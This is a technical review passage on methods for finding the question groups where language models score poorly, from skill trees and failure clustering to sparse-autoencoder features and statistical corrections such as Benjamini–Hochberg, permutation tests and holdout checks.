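A bank's message-sorting model has one task and a fixed list of intents, so developers can slice its results by intent. A general-purpose language model may write code, explain a contract and translate a recipe. Nobody has a complete list of its tasks, and many of its answers can't be checked against a label. Search methods that rely on correct and predicted labels, such as Domino, therefore can't be applied directly.

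Developers usually test these models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with a scoring rule, and average the scores. Some benchmarks sort their questions into categories. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) cite a result on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. Many benchmarks have no categories, or only broad ones. A slice's share of the data is also less informative than it is for a single product, because it depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmarks' creators included, not on what users ask.

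Slices matter more when leading models have nearly equal overall scores. A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on the slices, weighted by slice size, and the same is true of the difference between two models. If two models tie overall and one leads by 19 points on 5% of the questions, the other must lead by an average of one point on the remaining 95%. The 19-point difference could determine which model a hospital or law firm should use, but it doesn't show in the overall scores.

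Grading is harder too. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but longer answers often need an automatic judge.

### Grouping questions by the skill they need

EvalTree, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups questions by skill. A language model reads each question and its answer and writes a phrase for the skill required, such as "analysing how a price ceiling affects supply" for a question about rent control. The software converts the phrases to embeddings, divides them into clusters, and keeps dividing each cluster until every branch ends in a single question. The language model then names each cluster. The rent question might sit under "analysing market interventions", within the broader cluster "applying economic theory". Developers compute the tested model's accuracy on each cluster and report the clusters where accuracy is significantly low.

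The names make the results easy to read, and the same tree can be used for any model because building it uses no test results. But short names can be vague. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *COMPREHEND*, found that EvalTree's names averaged under six words on prompts from WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users. Their own method describes each group in a sentence or more and requires every prompt in the group to entail the description, so that anyone making the detailed request in the prompt is also making the general one in the description.

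COMPREHEND builds its hierarchy from the bottom up:

1. It pairs the prompts so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
2. A language model writes a "common prompt" for each pair, containing only what both prompts ask for.
3. A second model scores how well each original entails the common prompt, and the first model rewrites it if either score is too low.
4. The common prompts become the next level, and the process repeats until one remains.

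In one example, the first prompt is a request for a neural network that computes a simple logical function, and the second is a request for a longer version of an abstract about detecting network intrusions. Their common prompt is a request for a detailed technical document explaining how neural networks are structured. A description combining the two requests would be more specific, but neither prompt would entail it.

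The researchers built trees for 256 WildBench prompts. For each description, a language model looked at two random prompts from the group and estimated how much of the description each one supported. The lower of the two estimates averaged 41.7% for COMPREHEND and 22.6% for EvalTree. Prompting EvalTree for longer names reduced its average to 17.6%. COMPREHEND's descriptions are clearly better, but they often still include something that one of the two prompts doesn't support. Because every prompt must be paired with another, unusual prompts can be grouped with ones that have little in common with them.

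To test whether the hierarchy helps explain a model's results, Balakrishnan and colleagues had a language model read a tree of 64 prompts, with average scores for each group, and write a report of about 1,000 words. A language model then used the report to predict the score on each prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.45 with COMPREHEND and 0.36 with EvalTree. For Gemma 7B, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.19. The report summarised these same 64 prompts, so the test measures how much information the report preserved, not whether the weaknesses would appear in new prompts. On a larger set of 1,024 prompts, the coloured tree showed Llama 2 doing better than Gemma at creative writing and worse at reasoning, although the two models had almost the same average on the 64 prompts.

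### Growing a tree from the models' results

Questions that need similar skills may not be equally difficult for a model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, therefore use test results to decide how to divide the questions. At each branch, a language model reads the questions and reference answers, but no results, and proposes ten rules for dividing them into two to five groups. It then sorts the questions under every rule. Only at this point does the software look at the results, and it keeps the rule with the highest gain:

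gain = ½ × (fall in variance within models) + ½ × (rise in variance between models)

The variance within a model is the average of p(1 − p) over all the models, where p is a model's accuracy. It falls when a rule separates questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The variance between models is the average squared distance of their accuracies from the mean accuracy, and it rises when a rule exposes differences between the models.

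Suppose two models each answer 75% of 400 questions correctly, and a proposed rule splits the questions into 200 on economics and 200 on law. The first model gets 90% of the economics questions and 60% of the law questions right, and the second does the reverse. Within each model, the variance falls from 0.1875 to 0.165, the average of the two groups' variances (0.09 and 0.24). The variance between the models rises from zero to 0.15², or 0.0225. The fall and the rise are both 0.0225, so the gain is also 0.0225. A rule that separates long questions from short ones would have a gain of zero if both models scored 75% on each group. TIDE also multiplies the gain by a factor that penalises very unequal groups, then repeats the process within each group.

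The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They built the trees from half of the questions and checked them on the other half. The table shows averages over the five models. The rank correlation measures how well the weak groups kept their order of severity in the second half, where 1 means the order was the same. The drop is how many percentage points lower a model's accuracy was on the weak groups than overall.

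| Benchmark | Rank correlation, EvalTree | Rank correlation, TIDE | Drop, EvalTree | Drop, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.37 | 0.86 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.06 | 0.93 | 14.4 | 24.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 14.8 |

The first EvalTree correlation covers only four models, because the fifth had no usable result. TIDE's weak groups were much more consistent than EvalTree's, and on three benchmarks they were also weaker. On MMLU-Pro, EvalTree's average drop was slightly larger. BBH makes TIDE look better than it is, because the benchmark is already a collection of separate tasks, such as sorting words and closing brackets. Many groups in TIDE's tree correspond to one of these tasks, so simply breaking results down by task might have found much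 of the same weakness.

TIDE can also compare models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 85.2%. Within the tree, Claude led by 100% to 83.3% on microeconomics and by 81.0% to 61.9% on anatomy, while GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8% on contract law. On DROP, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall, but GPT-5.4, the newer model, scored 41.2 points lower on calculations with large numbers.

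These gaps may rest on very few questions. The paper doesn't give group sizes, but two models would score 77.8% and 88.9% if they answered seven and eight of nine questions correctly. The anatomy scores would be consistent with 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21. Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 100 questions per group, yet one published tree divides at most 1,500 questions into 31 final groups, an average of at most about 48 per group. Selecting the largest gaps from dozens of small groups also exaggerates the differences, so the examples are more useful for deciding what to test next than for estimating how far apart the models are.

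The same tree shows how an early split can spread one weakness across several branches. It first divides multiple-choice questions by the number of people or objects they involve, which puts questions about similar films in three branches. The gap between the two models is 57.6 points in one branch, which also contains other language questions, 66.7 in another and 100 in the third. A developer who read only the third might conclude that the weakness was confined to short lists of films.

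### Clustering questions by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) relies even more heavily on results. Saban works at Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. The single-turn study covers 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, where each task is one question with one answer. It keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models failed.

FailureScope represents each task by a list of 18 passes and failures, plus an embedding of its text that gets much less weight. Two tasks that the same models fail will usually be close together, even if one is about science and the other about arithmetic. A clustering algorithm groups nearby tasks, and GPT-5.4 names each group after reading five examples. The table shows failure rates for three of the resulting groups.

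| Group | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems about ages | 0% | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| Scientific reasoning | 2% | 2% | 88% | 73% |
| Business governance | 96% | 100% | 52% | 7% |

The first two groups look plausible. If the third is right, GPT-5.4 knows far less about business than a small model from 2023, which is hard to believe. Keeping only tasks that a recent model failed raises the recent models' failure rates, but it can't explain their results before that selection. All four recent models failed 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 453 of 500 basic Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. On HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, all four failed only 4 of 164. The MMLU and MBPP failures are more likely due to a fault in the prompts or the automatic grading than to a lack of ability.

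The suspect benchmarks supply 809 of the 836 tasks that all four models failed, and those 809 make up nearly two thirds of the tasks that FailureScope clustered. FailureScope may well have found real patterns in the recorded results, but some of them probably come from how the tasks were graded.

Saban tested whether the groups help to diagnose a new model. For each of the 18 models, FailureScope built the groups without that model's results, then chose a small number of tasks spread over all the groups to estimate where the model was weakest. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order of the groups matched the true one (1 is a perfect match, and unrelated orders average 0). With 50 tasks, tau was 0.81 for FailureScope, 0.64 for a sample balanced by benchmark and 0.34 for a random sample. This advantage disappears once other samples are large enough to cover the groups. With 100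 tasks, the sample balanced by benchmark did slightly better than FailureScope, 0.76 to 0.74.

The groups also depend on how the method fills gaps in the data. Twelve models had no results on three of the benchmarks, and over half of the entries in the results table were missing. Saban replaced each missing entry with that model's average and obtained 25 groups. Filling the gaps in other ways, or leaving them unfilled, gave between 10 and 14 groups.

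### Features from sparse autoencoders

A tree usually puts each question in one group at each level, but a question can involve law, arithmetic and a negation at the same time. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that can describe an input by several such features at once. It takes a long list of numbers, such as an embedding, and learns to rebuild it by adding together patterns from a large dictionary:

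embedding ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

"Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero, so each input uses only a few patterns. The network learns the dictionary without names or labels. People or a language model then read the inputs that use a pattern most strongly and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

BehaviorBox, by Tjuatja and Neubig, applies this approach to individual words. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each next word in an existing text. For every word, it combines an embedding of the context with the two probabilities, which are weighted enough to influence the patterns the autoencoder learns. The autoencoder has 3,000 patterns and uses about 50 per word. BehaviorBox then discards patterns on which the two models perform similarly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet names the rest. One slice contains the word "were" in conditional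 phrases such as "if you were".

The researchers compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. They measured overall performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The 13-billion-parameter versions had almost the same perplexity, 8.77 for Llama and 8.76 for OLMo, but Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better at predicting commas and certain spaces. The chat version of Llama 7B had a much worse perplexity than the original, 13.9 against 9.9, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, many of which concerned storytelling and common phrases.

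Tjuatja and Neubig also checked some of these findings on text that the models generated freely. They chose eight strings, such as commas and "https", that one of the 13-billion-parameter models had predicted better than the other, and counted how often each model produced them. For six of the eight, the frequencies differed significantly in the expected direction. This confirms that the features describe real differences in how the models write, but it doesn't show that either model is more useful, since writing more commas may not make a model's sentences better.

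Competency Gaps, the method of Bohacek and colleagues, uses an autoencoder trained on a language model's internal activity. As the model reads a question, the autoencoder shows which concepts are active and how strongly. The score for a concept on one benchmark is an average weighted by this activity:

concept score = Σ (activity × result) / Σ activity

Suppose a concept has an activity of 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong, 0.2 on one it gets right and 0 on another it gets right. The concept score is 0.2/1.0, or 20%, although the model answered two of the three questions correctly. The method then averages the scores across benchmarks and gives each benchmark equal weight.

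The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks. The concepts the model handled best included stepping through sequences in a program, while those it handled worst included "Mathematical addition operator in calculations" and "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". The method can also find gaps in the benchmarks, such as the 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that appeared in none of the ten.

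The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, reasoning, facts and bias, and a concept's score records whether the model answered those questions correctly while the concept was active. The low score for polite refusal therefore doesn't show that the model refuses badly. The researchers also warn that a concept may score badly just because it is active on the hardest questions. Concept names can be misleading too. One low-scoring concept was named for adjusting the contrast of images, which Llama 3.1 8B can't process, but it was actually active on scripts and tutorials about photo editing.

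Removing a random 20% of the questions changed the scores very little, and an autoencoder from a different model, Gemma 2, produced similar themes. These checks show that the results are fairly stable, but only on the same benchmarks. A stronger test would be to collect new questions that involve a weak concept, match them in difficulty with other questions, and see whether the model still does worse on them.

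### Diagnosing by language and culture

Multilingual benchmarks already record language, but the number of possible comparisons makes them difficult to analyze. *MADE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 8.66 million results from 33 model families on 11 benchmarks, covering 26 languages and 34 cultures. Its system has five components, each a language model with its own instructions. A planner selects models, benchmarks and languages based on a user's question. One analyst uses ordinary software to compute scores for the relevant slices, and another retrieves individual answers. A reviewer checks for unsupported claims and for conclusions that assume other languages work like English, and the last component writes the report.

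On MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, the model with the best overall score did 12.8 points worse in Swahili than another model of similar quality. In a comparison of two releases of one model, accuracy rose by only 0.36 points, but the new release corrected 67 wrong answers and got 65 previously correct ones wrong. A net gain of two answers would be 0.36% of about 560 questions, so nearly a quarter of the results changed. Some of these changes may be random, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Running each release twice would show how many.

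MADE uses recorded properties to select and explain slices more than it discovers new ones. Its main tests measured the quality of its reports, not whether the gaps they described reappeared on new questions.

### Grouping by meaning or by behaviour

Skill descriptions are easy to understand and reuse, but a clear description can fit questions that a model answers well. Chen and colleagues also tested TextDiff, a method in which a language model reads the tested model's successes and failures and lists its apparent weaknesses. In 4 of 20 cases, the tested model did better on new questions from the supposedly weak group than it did overall.

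The most useful TIDE experiment kept the rules that a language model had proposed for dividing the questions, but chose among them at random instead of by results. The average drop on the weak groups shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5, while the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. Sensible descriptions are apparently enough to produce groups with a stable order, but finding groups where a model does much worse requires that model's results. The high rank correlations in the earlier table are therefore weaker evidence for TIDE than the size of the drops.

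Clustering tasks by results alone produces groups that are hard to name. For an earlier version with 15 groups, Saban had a second language model check whether sampled tasks fitted the name of their group. Only 54.7% did. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic groups but 30.0% for the parts of the largest group. Tasks that every model fails have identical results, so clustering can't separate them by the reason for failure. Better models make this problem worse, because tasks that every model passes also have identical results.

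TIDE's groups have names from the start, but these can be wrong too. On a set of very difficult questions, one rule divided the questions into four kinds of mathematics and one group for physical, chemical and biological systems. The example question for the scientific group is about Father Brown, the fictional detective. The rule had no group for literature, so the language model had to put the question in one of the five.

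Groups based on results may also fit only the models that supplied them. With ten tasks, FailureScope reached a tau of 0.94 when the tested model's own results were used to build the groups, but only 0.33 when they were left out. All the models in this test were of similar ability, and Saban doesn't expect groups built from older models to suit much stronger ones without being rebuilt. TIDE's main test held out questions but not models, so it doesn't show whether groups fit new models. TIDE also applied trees from MMLU to MMLU-Pro and the reverse, and all five models still did worse on the weak groups, by 1.6 to 11.7 points. But the two benchmarks are closely related, and the models were the same.

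A readable rule chosen by its effect on performance is probably the most practical option for developers who want to act on the results, because they can apply it to new questions and models. Clusters without clear names are more useful for choosing questions for a small test.

### When the judge has weak slices

All these methods treat the recorded score as the truth, but an automatic judge can be less accurate on some slices, as in the lost-card example. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

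measured error = e · s + (1 − e) · f

Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong on each of three slices, but the judge isn't equally good at grading them:

| Slice | True error | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 20% | 90% | 2% | 19.6% |
| Long legal explanations | 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Answers in Swahili | 20% | 90% | 15% | 30.0% |

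The developers would conclude that the model was good at law and weak in Swahili, and might spend months collecting Swahili training data. A method that groups questions by results would also tend to put the wrongly rejected Swahili answers together, especially if the judge rejected similar answers from every model. FailureScope's business group may have formed this way, although the fault there was probably in a simple checking program or the prompts.

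Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.8 points on the short factual answers and 4.8 on the legal ones. If the judge favors one model's style, it can create a gap where none exists. On the factual slice, if the judge rejected 10% of the other model's right answers instead of 2%, that model's measured error would rise from 19.6% to 26.0%.

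A judge's overall agreement with people is an aggregate metric, so it can hide such differences. Balakrishnan and colleagues had crowd workers check their judge on 30 descriptions. On average, the workers said that prompts in a group supported 66.4% of its description, and the judge's average was 65.7%. But on individual items, the correlation between one worker and the judge was only 0.29. The correlation between workers was even lower, at 0.12, so the human scores were not a reliable standard. Averaging the workers' scores raised the correlation with the judge to 0.43. The study was too small to show whether the judge was worse on some kinds of prompt.

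In the MADE evaluation, a Gemini model graded reports by eight systems on the same 54 questions in 15 languages. All eight systems received higher average scores in Turkish than in English, including MADE, which averaged 8.47 in Turkish and 7.34 in English. The systems may have written better reports in Turkish, or the judge may have graded Turkish more leniently. MADE and its competitors all used another Gemini model to write their reports, so a general preference for Gemini's style wouldn't explain why MADE came first. Multilingual experts also preferred MADE's reports in 87.9% of comparisons. That supports the ranking of the systems, but doesn't show that the judge applied the same standard in every language.

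Again, the remedy is to have people label answers from the slice itself, including some that the judge accepted. In the legal example, regrading only the rejected answers would reveal errors in 10% of the slice's answers, half the true rate.

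## How can a real weakness be told from a chance result?

A confidence interval is enough for a slice that developers chose in advance. If they measured many slices and picked the worst, they also need to account for that selection.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the slice is no harder for the model than the other inputs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if that hypothesis is true. Developers who test at the 5% level report a slice when p is 0.05 or less, so they wrongly report about 5% of the slices that are no harder. If they run m independent tests and there are no real weaknesses, the chance of at least one false alarm is

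1 − 0.95^m

This is 64% for 20 tests and, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out, over 99% for a hundred.

Chance also exaggerates the size of a weakness. Suppose a model gets 10% of inputs wrong in each of 20 slices, and the developers label 30 inputs per slice. A given slice has a 7% chance of showing six or more errors, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 20 will. So the developers would usually see a "worst slice" with an error rate of at least 20%, when the true rate is 10%. If they labelled new inputs from that slice, the error rate would average 10%.

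Automated searches run far more than 20 tests. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues' AutoSlicer, a Google system, found 317 slices with significantly low accuracy among 30,000 candidates. Its threshold was p < 0.01, so chance alone could have produced up to about 300. The comparison is rough because the 317 exclude slices that lie inside other significant slices. Some of the 317 are probably real weaknesses, but the researchers describe no correction for the number of tests, so a developer can't tell how many.

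### Slice Finder's two tests

Chung and colleagues require a slice to pass two tests. One is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same size or variance:

t = (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice / inputs in the slice + variance elsewhere / inputs elsewhere)

A large t gives a small p-value. The other test is whether the effect size, which does not depend on the number of inputs, reaches the minimum described earlier. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.3 very large.

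In the earlier example of 10,000 bank messages, the assistant got 40% of the 400 negated card messages wrong and 3% of the other 9,600. This gives t = 15 and an effect size of 1.01, so the slice easily passes both tests. If the slice had only ten messages and four errors, the effect size would be the same, but t would fall to 2.4 and p would be about 0.02. With large slices, even a very small difference can pass the significance test. If the error rates were 3.5% and 3% in two groups of 100,000, t would be 6.3, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the effect size would be only 0.03.

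In most of their experiments, Chung and colleagues assumed that every slice was statistically significant, and they evaluated the significance tests separately. These experiments included the one that produced the seven-person slice mentioned earlier.

### Alpha-investing

The simplest way to correct for many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses. Developers also have to know the number of tests in advance, and in a lattice search they don't know it until the search stops.

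Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, a method that Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, introduced for tests that arrive one at a time. The search starts with a budget, called wealth, and stakes part of it on each test. The stake is also the threshold for that test:

- If p is at or below the stake, the search reports the slice and its wealth rises by a fixed amount, usually 0.05.
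- If p is above the stake, its wealth falls by stake / (1 − stake).

Slice Finder starts with wealth of 0.05 and risks all of it on each test. Its first p-value threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. If the first slice has p = 0.001, wealth rises to 0.10 and the next threshold to about 0.091. If the second slice then has p = 0.2, wealth falls to zero and the search can't report any more slices. Risking everything makes sense only if the real weaknesses are tested first, and Slice Finder tries to arrange that by testing larger slices before smaller ones.

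*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes more cautious rules. One keeps a chosen share of the wealth after every failed test. If the share is 90%, the wealth never runs out, but 20 failed tests in a row reduce it to 12% of its starting value, and the search can then report only slices with very small p-values. Another rule stakes less wealth on tests with little data, which suits small slices.

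Alpha-investing limits the ratio of the expected number of false discoveries to the expected number of all discoveries. Foster and Stine acknowledge that this is a weaker guarantee than limiting the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of discoveries that are false. The 2016 paper also assumes independent tests, but the slices in a lattice often share members.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

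When all the p-values are available at once, developers can control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position k with (k/m) × q, where q is the highest false discovery rate they will accept. They find the last p-value that meets its threshold and report that slice and every slice above it in the list. Here is an example with five slices and q = 5%:

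| Position | Slice | p-value | Threshold | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost cards | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | Negation | 0.022 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | Foreign currency | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | Over 40 words | 0.048 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | Sent before noon | 0.600 | 0.05 | no |

Negation does not meet its own threshold, but the procedure still reports it because the slice below it meets its threshold. Without any correction, the developers would report four slices. With the Bonferroni correction, which requires p ≤ 0.01, they would report only lost cards.

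The 5% is an average over many such searches, so one list of three could still contain a false discovery. The guarantee also depends on including every slice the developers tested. If they looked at 50 slices and entered only the five most promising, the thresholds would be ten times too high. They can shorten the list afterwards, for example to the slices where errors do the most harm. The 2016 paper proves that this keeps the false discovery rate under control if the tests are independent and the choice doesn't depend on the p-values.

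### Permutation tests

Welch's test is approximate, and it is inaccurate when a small slice contains a handful of errors. A permutation test avoids this approximation. The developers keep the model's errors fixed, randomly shuffle which inputs belong to the slice, and recompute the difference in error rates. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. For a single slice, a formula gives the exact p-value without shuffling. In the example with four errors in ten messages, the formula gives p = 0.00015, compared with about 0.02 from Welch's test, so the evidence of a real weakness is much stronger than Welch's test suggests.

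Shuffling can also correct for comparing many slices. The developers shuffle the errors instead of the slice memberships, compute the difference for every slice, and record only the largest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how bad the worst slice would look by chance. In the opening example, the worst of 20 equally difficult slices would have six or more errors in roughly three quarters of shuffles, so a slice with six errors would not suggest a real weakness. This method handles overlapping slices well because each shuffle leaves the overlaps intact.

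Permutation tests assume that the inputs are interchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. They can give false alarms when many inputs come from one customer or template, because those inputs tend to succeed or fail together.

### A separate holdout set

Developers can set aside part of the labelled data before a search begins and measure the resulting slices on it. Because this holdout data wasn't used to choose the slices, the selection doesn't exaggerate the results measured on it. A holdout set is especially useful when a clustering algorithm or a person proposed the slices, because nobody can count how many alternatives were considered.

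The 2016 paper shows that a holdout set doesn't fully solve the problem. If a false pattern has to reach p ≤ 0.05 in both halves of the data, its chance of passing is 0.05², or 0.25%. Across 25 such patterns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 6%, far below the 72% without a holdout set but still slightly above the 5% target. Developers can meet the target by applying a correction on the holdout set, which needs to count only the slices that survived the search.

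The greater drawback of splitting the data is that it reduces power, the probability that a test detects a weakness of a given size when it exists. In the paper's example, a test that uses all the data has a power of 99%. With half the data, the power is 87%, and the chance of detecting the weakness in both halves is only 76%. The loss is worse for a rare slice, since 20 examples become ten in each half.

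### JANUS, a procedure with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine shuffling with a holdout set in a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and has three steps:

1. On the discovery half of the data, compute the difference in error rate between inputs with and without each property.
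2. Create decoys by picking properties at random from the list and shuffling their yes and no values. Use the decoys to set a threshold for the size of the difference.
3. On the holdout half, confirm a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

To set the threshold, JANUS estimates what proportion of the selected properties are false:

estimated false proportion = (properties / decoys) × decoys that pass / properties that pass

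It uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. For example, with ten properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass if at most 12 decoys also pass.

The researchers tested JANUS on the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. In a controlled audit of 160 questions, the model had to find a renewal code in a document made up of tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code. Others needed a chain of three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The documents also varied in layout, in the position of the needed rows, and in whether they contained rows with confusingly similar names. The model got 58 questions wrong, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

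| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference, discovery | Difference, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
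| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Repantis and colleagues deliberately included the long chains as a known difficulty, so the main finding shows that JANUS can recover a very large effect. They then repeated the random split 200 times. JANUS confirmed the long-chain property in all 200 splits, but the late rows in only 144 and the triple combination in only 132.

JANUS confirmed no weaknesses on two public benchmarks. The model got 44% wrong on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several paragraphs, and 51% wrong on 115 of the shorter items in LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. SliceLine, the search method described earlier, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. Those groups combined several properties, and JANUS did not test the same combinations, so its result doesn't prove that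 the groups' high error rates were due to chance.

A difference selected from many comparisons can shrink a lot on held-out data. In a separate analysis of 34 LongBench v2 properties, the error rate in the discovery half was 36 points lower on items with many names and similar phrases than on other items. The p-value was 0.008 before a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment and 0.28 after it. In the holdout half, the difference was 5 points.

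### Decoys or standard tests?

Standard tests did at least as well. With q = 10% and the same holdout check, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure confirmed the same six properties in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. With q = 5%, it confirmed two.

To count false reports, the researchers shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. They then recorded how often each method reported a weakness.

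| Chance of any false report | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled audit | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. A single property can pass if its difference is larger than every decoy's. If no pattern is real, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a property about 29% of the time (41 in 141). Ties and overlaps between properties lower this somewhat. In a further simulation, using 1,000 decoys reduced the chance of a false report after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%. Since exact p-values are easy to compute for yes-or-no properties, Benjamini–Hochberg with a holdout check is the better default.

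### When a language model proposes the patterns

JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg both need a list of candidates. A language model that investigates another model can generate a new hypothesis after every result, and it usually also judges which hypotheses the evidence supports. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested five such methods at Google DeepMind. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates between 40% and nearly 100%.

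They reduced these rates with e-values, which work like winnings from a bet. A tester starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new batch of results. If the hypothesis is true, the expected winnings never exceed $1, however long the betting continues, so the tester can look at the results and decide whether to collect more. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg then reports k patterns if each has an e-value of at least

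planned number of hypotheses / (k × q)

With 20 planned hypotheses and q = 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 200, while ten patterns need only 20 each. The guarantee holds even if the hypotheses overlap. Adding this step lowered false discovery rates to around the 10% target but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

Part of that loss comes from fixing the number of hypotheses beforehand. A tester who plans for 40 and tries 20 faces a threshold twice as high as necessary. The researchers' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, DISCO restricts what information from earlier results the search can use, and it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or after a set number of rounds. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

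### What an empty result means

JANUS's empty results on the two benchmarks say little about whether the model had weak slices there. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property really did raise the error rate from a baseline of 40%, then counted how often JANUS confirmed it:

| True difference | Controlled audit | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
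| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

Reaching 80% power required a difference in error rates of 36 to 37 percentage points in the first two set-ups and 46 to 47 in the third. If a property raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, an audit in MuSiQue's case would miss it about nine times in ten. The simulation assumed that half of the inputs had the property, which makes a difference easiest to detect.

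The researchers give a formula for how many holdout inputs the last step needs. If the true difference is 15 points and half the holdout inputs belong to the slice, an 80% chance of passing requires about 280 holdout inputs. These audits had 60 to 80. If only 5% belong to the slice, it requires about 1,470. The discovery step needs additional data.

JANUS requires a difference of at least ten points on the holdout set, so more data won't help it confirm smaller true differences. It can confirm a true difference of 5 points only if the difference measured on the holdout set is at least twice as large.

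An evaluation may find no weak slice only because its sample was small. Developers can make this uncertainty visible by reporting a confidence interval for each difference between groups. For a property shared by half of the 150 MuSiQue questions, the 95% interval extends about 16 points to either side of the estimate, so even an estimated difference of zero would not show that the model does equally well on both groups.

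### Partial pooling

If developers can't label more inputs, they can make noisy estimates steadier by borrowing information from other slices. Partial pooling pulls each slice's measured rate towards a common value, and pulls hardest where there are few labels:

pooled estimate = g × measured rate + (1 − g) × common rate

g = variance between slices / (variance between slices + sampling variance of this slice's rate)

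Suppose the slices of a test set have an average error rate of 10%, and their true rates typically differ from that average by about 5 points. In one slice, the model gets 5 of 20 inputs wrong, a measured rate of 25%. The weight on that measured rate, g, is 0.21, so the pooled estimate is 13%. If the slice is ordinary and the sample was unlucky, 13% is a clearly better estimate than 25%.

The same formula can hide a slice that really is weak. Suppose the model's true error rate on lost cards is 40%, and the sample happens to show exactly that:

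| Labels in the slice | Measured rate | g | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0.17 | 15% |
| 200 | 40% | 0.68 | 30% |
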